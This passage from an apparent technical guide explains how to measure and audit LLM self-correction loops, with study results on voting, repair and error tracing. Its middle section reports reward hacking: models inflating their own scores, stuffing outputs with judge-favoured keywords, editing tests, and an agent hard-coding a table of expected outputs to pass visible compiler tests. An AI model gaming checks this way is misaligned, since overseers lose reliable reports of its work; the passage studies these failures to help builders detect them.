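CyberCorrect borrows two measures of instability from control theory, the study of systems that adjust themselves through feedback. Overshoot is a correction that makes an answer worse. Oscillation is an answer that changes and then changes back, as when a total goes from $110,500 to $100,500 and back to $110,500. CyberCorrect reports the share of tasks in which each occurs at least once:

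| | Final accuracy | Overshoot | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic request to reconsider | 61.2% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Self-Refine | 70.3% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| CyberCorrect without returning to earlier versions | 77.1% | 15.6% | 4.2% |
| Full CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |

The full system saves every version and gives each one an error score from 0 to 1. If a revision raises the score by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version. If the answer goes back to what it was two versions earlier, the system stops and returns the version with the lowest score.

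Overshoot here means a rise in the system's own error score, so the overshoot rate misses undetected corruptions and includes false alarms about good revisions. The same score also triggers the return to an earlier version, so the lower overshoot rate is weaker evidence than the higher accuracy. A builder who knows the right answers can instead count the corruptions in each round.

CyberCorrect's stopping rule is also flawed because it treats an answer as settled when its error score changes by less than 0.05, whatever the score is. A draft that scores 0.6 before and after a revision would count as finished, although the system classifies anything above 0.3 as a likely error. The sales loop should release a stable summary only if the summary also passes the checks.

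Oscillation is easier to measure because a program can compare the versions without knowing the right answer. It should compare the answers, not the kinds of error. On one of Arimbur's problems, Llama 4 Scout's program failed with a type error, then a wrong result, then another type error, and passed on the next attempt. A rule that stopped when the same kind of error came back would have ended the loop one round too early.

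Going back to the best version requires a score that identifies it. Test results can often provide one, but a model's rating of its own work is riskier because the gap between the rating and the true quality tends to grow over the rounds. Liu and Meng found that a stopping method based on confidence halted harmful rounds, but that asking the model to state its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

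### Using the same calls for independent attempts

One draft and three rounds of validation and adjustment take seven model calls. A builder could also use those calls to get seven independent answers and take the most common one. Voting has no validator to raise false alarms and no adjuster to damage a draft, and the calls can run at the same time.

Majority voting works when the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 70% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right 84% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting can't fix a consistent misreading, such as using the wrong three months for the second quarter.

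In an experiment by Huang and colleagues on grade-school mathematics, a vote among nine responses beat a debate that used the same number. CyberCorrect reports that its own loop beat voting, scoring 79.8% against 67.5% for a vote among five answers. But the loop's validator generates five solutions as part of its check, and the loop makes further calls for confidence ratings, logic checks and revisions. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would win with equal computation.

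In code, tests can pick out a working program, so a vote is unnecessary. Arimbur compared up to five attempts with error messages against five independent programs for each HumanEval problem:

| | Solved by repair | Solved by at least one of five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

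The differences are small, from zero to six problems out of 164, and the independent attempts used more random sampling. Arimbur also reports that repair always used fewer tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair used 112,000 and the independent attempts used 231,000. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the independent attempts generated all five programs for every problem. The published counts imply about 236 calls for repair and 820 for the independent attempts. If the independent attempts had also stopped at the first pass and needed a similar number of calls to repair, they would have used roughly 70,000 tokens, fewer than repair did.

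An earlier study, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), found one set-up in which repair with up to 22 programs had a success rate 0.97 times that of 22 independently generated programs. When a human programmer, rather than GPT-4, explained the errors, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Repair is most likely to be worth the model calls it uses when the validator can supply information that a new attempt would not have.

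Repair and new attempts also tend to succeed on the same tasks. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, repair was 36 times as likely to fix a failed program if at least one other first attempt at the task had passed. If several independent attempts all fail, trying a different model, supplying a missing source or asking a person is probably a better use of effort than running more rounds.

Without tests or a clear majority, someone still has to choose among the attempts. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026) had models answer 86 competition mathematics problems eight times each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer for 54.7% of the problems but picked a right one for only 41.9%. So if a model has to select the best attempt, choosing a validator is a problem again.

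Whole documents rarely match word for word, so a simple vote won't work on seven sales summaries. Instead, a program can extract the total and the date from each summary, and the loop can take a separate vote on each. For figures already in the spreadsheet, a direct lookup takes less compute than either kind of vote.

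## Testing whether errors were fixed or hidden

A loop that revises text until its validator accepts it will usually end with a high pass rate. That rate rises when the adjuster fixes errors, but also when it hides them in wording the validator doesn't flag. Because the adjuster works from the validator's report, any edit that clears the report looks like a success. Testing whether errors were fixed or hidden therefore requires a separate score that the loop doesn't use.

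Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising a score without advancing the goal it stands for. It doesn't require any intent to deceive.

### Better scores without better text

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a model's scores with human scores in a loop that edited 23 college application essays. For five rounds, the same model scored each essay, gave feedback and rewrote it. Human graders scored the versions with the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores stayed high to the end, while the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4 also scored its essays too high, but the human scores were rising by the later rounds.

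A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the loop's history, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the loop's scores and the human ones was clear when the writing and judging prompts contained the same number of earlier versions, but not statistically significant when the numbers differed. Pan and colleagues therefore suspect that shared context causes the inflation. However, with only 23 essays per setting, a real gap could easily go undetected, and later work finds inflation without shared context.

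In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. The same model judged each program from the problem and the code alone, and hidden tests showed which programs worked. With one program per problem, the model approved about 47%, and 27% passed the tests. When it could pick from 16, it approved about 88% of its picks, but only 29% passed. The model didn't revise any programs, but a loop that retries until the validator approves makes a similar selection. More attempts make the loop more likely to produce an error that the validator misses.

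Adding judges did not solve the problem. In another experiment, Zhou trained a model on its own approval of its answers to grade-school problems. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of three models from different families accepted an answer only if all three approved. It accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards.

Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Lower accuracy allows a larger gap between pass rate and accuracy, because the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of outputs that are wrong. With reasoning on and a related set of problems, accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was 8.6 points.

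Requiring the judge to write its own answer before comparing did help. Its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1% on a set of 128 questions, almost all of which it could solve itself. In the coding test, the same rule made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

A loop can also pick up keywords that a validator rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised the instructions for a model that finds defects and explains them. The paper reports that the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the revised instructions made the model start every explanation with a stock opening full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*), but the model's precision at finding defects did not change.

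Wahi also points out that a generous score is not always harmful. If a validator overrates every text by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. A gap between the validator's score and the true quality may therefore have existed from the start. A gap that grows from the first version to the last is better evidence that the loop is exploiting the validator.

### Programs that pass only the tests they can see

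Errors can be measured more cleanly in code, because the loop can use one set of tests and the evaluator another. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fix 449 reported bugs in real software. A model also generated a test for each bug from its description. If a fix failed that test, the loop revised the fix for up to 15 rounds. Each project's own tests stayed hidden until the end.

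| | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Passed the generated test before revision | 229 |
| Came to pass it through revision | 22 |
| Passed the hidden tests, out of those 22 | 8 |
| Had passed the hidden tests before revision, out of those 8 | 1 |
| Right before revision and wrong afterwards | 2 |
| Net gain in right fixes | 5 |

Judged by the generated tests alone, the loop made 22 repairs. It actually made seven, and it broke two fixes that had been correct. It also edited the test in four of the 22 cases. Showing the model only a pass or fail result instead of the test didn't solve the problem. Of the 14 fixes that then started passing, eight still failed the hidden tests.

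Newer models have the same problem on larger jobs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features that the specification required to work together. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones.

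In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to compute the right outputs for the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop kept the table because it passed more of the visible tests.

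Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an unfinished program would show a gap even if the model hadn't tried to game the tests. They also found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare. The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database program but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

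More rounds did not reliably close the gap, and in an earlier study by the same team, more rounds widened it. Agents in that study tried to speed up 43 pieces of GPU code. The visible score measured each piece alone, and the hidden score measured a full training run that used it. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100.

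The team also had the agents review their history for signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score jumped. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics code but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation puzzles, so self-review is not a dependable safeguard.

It is unclear whether stronger models reduce the problem. In SpecBench they had smaller gaps, but *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more on them. Both findings could hold, since a more capable model is better at building what the specification requires and may also be better at cheating on a test it can't honestly pass.

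### Saving versions and scoring them outside the loop

An audit needs every version of the text, the validator's report and verdict on each, the change log and the computed diff. With only the final text, an evaluator can find errors but can't tell which stage made them. *Correction and Corruption* similarly recommends recording outcomes at each operation so that a builder can measure each step separately. Saved versions also let a builder recover an earlier version that was better.

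The evaluator then scores the first and last versions with the same outside check. Scoring only the last version would credit the loop with everything the generator had already got right. In Zhou's experiments, the outside check never appeared in a prompt or influenced training. A correction loop must also not use it to decide when to stop or which version to keep.

The check should cover what the validator does not. Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had passed an established suite of more than 900 programs, and it scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. The established suite tested only valid programs.

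For the sales summary, a second program that adds the three figures would miss the same errors as the validator. Before reading the summary, a person could list what it should contain, including the date of the new prices and the note on returns, and then compare both versions with the list.

An outside check loses its value if the builder keeps adjusting the loop to improve its score on that check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a related failure, in which developers tuned a model judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a set of 15 software directories. Across the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the 15 were part of that set, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. A builder should set some documents aside for a final measurement and not look at the results on them before then.

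### Planting errors

Natural errors can be too rare to test a validator properly, so the evaluator next adds one known error to each of several correct drafts and records its location. The evaluator also runs untouched drafts through the loop, in random order, to measure false rejections.

Testing the re-check requires planting a separate set of errors in the adjuster's edits. For example, after the adjuster returns a correct summary, a program changes 28 March to 28 April and passes the text on. The altered text must replace the adjuster's reply in the same position in the prompt, because models are worse at catching errors in their own turn.

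The evaluator also has to check what happened to each planted error. Suppose the loop marks 70 of 100 planted errors as fixed, but the adjuster restored the right value in only 50 of those cases. In 12 others it wrote another wrong value, and in the remaining 8 it deleted the statement.

The test should include a few tasks that can't be completed with the data provided. For example, if the spreadsheet lacks the online figure, the loop should stop and report that it can't calculate the total. If a summary passes validation with a complete total, it must contain an invented number.

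### What "96% passed" conceals

The next step compares the validator's verdicts with the outside score. Consider the earlier loop that starts with 900 right outputs out of 1,000, corrects 30 and spoils 18. It ends with 912 right and 88 wrong. Suppose the adjuster revises only the drafts that the validator rejects, and the outside check gives these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
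| First drafts that passed | 830 | 30 | 860 |
| First drafts that the validator rejected | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Final versions that passed | 900 | 60 | 960 |
| Final versions that the validator rejected | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Although 96% of the outputs passed, only 91.2% are correct. Of the 960 that passed, 60 contain a hidden error, a hidden-error rate of 6.25%. The report can truthfully state the 96% pass rate, but a reader might take it to mean that 96% of the outputs are correct, or that every output that passed is correct.

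The change over the loop is more worrying. The pass rate rose by 10 points, from 86% to 96%, while accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Wrong outputs fell from 100 to 88, but the number that the validator approved doubled from 30 to 60. The hidden-error rate among outputs that passed therefore rose from 3.5% to about 6.3%, so someone who trusts the validator's approval is worse off after the loop.

The difference between the pass rate and accuracy is useful as a warning, but it understates the problem. Zhou breaks it down as

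pass rate − accuracy = (share wrong × false acceptance rate) − (share right × false rejection rate)

Here the validator accepts 60 of the 88 wrong outputs and rejects 12 of the 912 right ones. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel, so the pass rate exceeds accuracy by 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8 points. If the validator had rejected 60 right outputs instead of 12, the pass rate would have equalled accuracy even though 120 verdicts were wrong.

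It would be more honest to report that 960 of 1,000 outputs passed, that an outside check found errors in 6.25% of those 960, and that 40 outputs still need human attention.

### Tracing the errors that remain

The saved versions show where each remaining error began and which stages let it through. The evaluator finds the earliest version that contains the error, then reads the validator's reports from that point on. An output with several errors needs a separate trace for each. If every wrong output in the example contains one error, the result might be:

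| Origin of the error | Passed | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The generator made it, and the validator missed it in the first draft | 30 | 0 |
| The generator made it, and the adjuster failed to fix it after a report | 19 | 21 |
| The adjuster introduced it | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 60 | 28 |

A perfect re-check of the revised outputs would catch 30 of the 60 hidden errors. It would miss the other 30 because they are in outputs that the adjuster never revised. Catching those requires a better validator for first drafts. Narrower edits would help most with the 18 errors that the adjuster introduced.

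### How many cases to test

A small test can miss a harmful corruption rate. If the true rate is γ, the chance of seeing no corruption in n correct drafts is (1 − γ)ⁿ. For 300 drafts and a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. So if none of 300 correct drafts is corrupted, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate when no corruption is seen is 3/n.

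The number of drafts a builder needs depends on the break-even point. If 95% of drafts start out right and the loop corrects 30% of the wrong ones, the highest harmless corruption rate is

0.30 × 0.05/0.95 = 1.6%

Ruling out a higher rate takes about 190 correct drafts if the loop corrupts none of them, about 300 if it corrupts one, and about 400 if it corrupts two.

A good loop can fail the smaller test of 190 drafts. If it corrupts 0.5% of drafts on average, it has only a 39% chance of finishing the test without a corruption. Planning for several hundred drafts from the start is safer.

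The correction rate is also uncertain, and it is harder to estimate because wrong drafts are scarce. A test of 1,000 drafts at 95% accuracy contains only 50 wrong ones. If the loop corrects 15 of them, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. At 19%, the break-even corruption rate drops to 1.0%, and the builder needs about 300 clean cases instead of 190.

The evaluator can estimate the hidden-error rate from a random sample of the passed outputs. Twelve errors in a sample of 200 would give an estimate of 6%, with an interval of about 3.5% to 10%. That is precise enough to show that "96% passed" is misleading, but not to compare two similar loops.

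All these figures depend on the cases being independent. Zhou found no false acceptances among about 380 wrong answers in one test and put the upper limit on the false acceptance rate at 1.0%. But the answers came from repeated runs over the same 128 questions, so they provide less evidence than answers to 380 separate questions would. Likewise, 300 numbers from ten sales summaries are not 300 independent cases, because one misreading can affect every number in a summary.

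### Where the audit can mislead

Planted errors are often easier to catch than natural ones, as Wu and colleagues found with the models they trained, so a validator's recall on planted errors probably overestimates its recall on natural ones. Natural errors saved from earlier runs, along with the drafts that contained them, make a more realistic test set.

Outside checks make mistakes too. Suppose the check in the worked example misses 10% of the 60 hidden errors and wrongly flags 2% of the 900 correct outputs that passed. It would flag 54 real errors and 18 false ones, so the measured hidden-error rate would be 7.5% instead of the true 6.25%. A person can correct much of this inaccuracy by reviewing the cases where the check and the validator disagree.

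The outside check itself needs testing. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) notes that benchmarks usually approve a generated software test if it fails on the faulty program and passes on one known fix. Such a test could still reject a different correct fix or accept a plausible wrong one, so *SWEPatchTest* pairs 619 tasks with fixes from a range of coding agents. A builder can do something similar by having a person label some of the saved versions and comparing those labels with the outside check's results.

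Open-ended text may not have a right-or-wrong score. A reference answer helps a model judge when only one answer is acceptable. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), it raised the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong items) from 0.645 to 0.919. With summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a reference seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences as wrong, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring rules.

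For such text, several narrower scores are more informative than a single overall score. Huang's review of methods against false statements recommends measuring faithfulness to a source, factual correctness, informativeness and coverage separately. For example, if a document names a former office-holder as the current one, copying the name is faithful to the document but factually wrong. An adjuster can also raise the share of supported sentences by deleting everything doubtful, and only a coverage score would show the loss.

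Style and depth still need human judgment. Pan and colleagues never showed a grader two versions from the same editing run, so graders could not compare a version with an earlier draft. A builder can do the same, or show people the first and last versions side by side in random order and ask which is better.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Concealment leaves the problem in place and removes whatever exposed it. The outside score, the validator's verdicts and the saved versions together usually separate it from repair, miscorrection and corruption:

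| | Outside check | Validator | Sign in the saved versions | Sales example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Wrong, then right | Rejects, then passes | The flagged passage and everything that depends on it now match the source | Total changes from $110,500 to $100,500 |
| Miscorrection | Wrong both times | Rejects, then passes or rejects again | A new value replaces the old one but also conflicts with the source | Total changes from $110,500 to $105,000 |
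| Corruption | Right, then wrong | Often has no complaint about the passage before or after | A correct passage has changed, often with no matching report | Date changes from 28 March to 28 April |
| Concealment | Wrong, then still wrong or incomplete | Rejects, then passes | The adjuster has deleted the claim, made it vaguer, altered another figure to fit or changed the test | Online sales rise to $32,800, or the total disappears |
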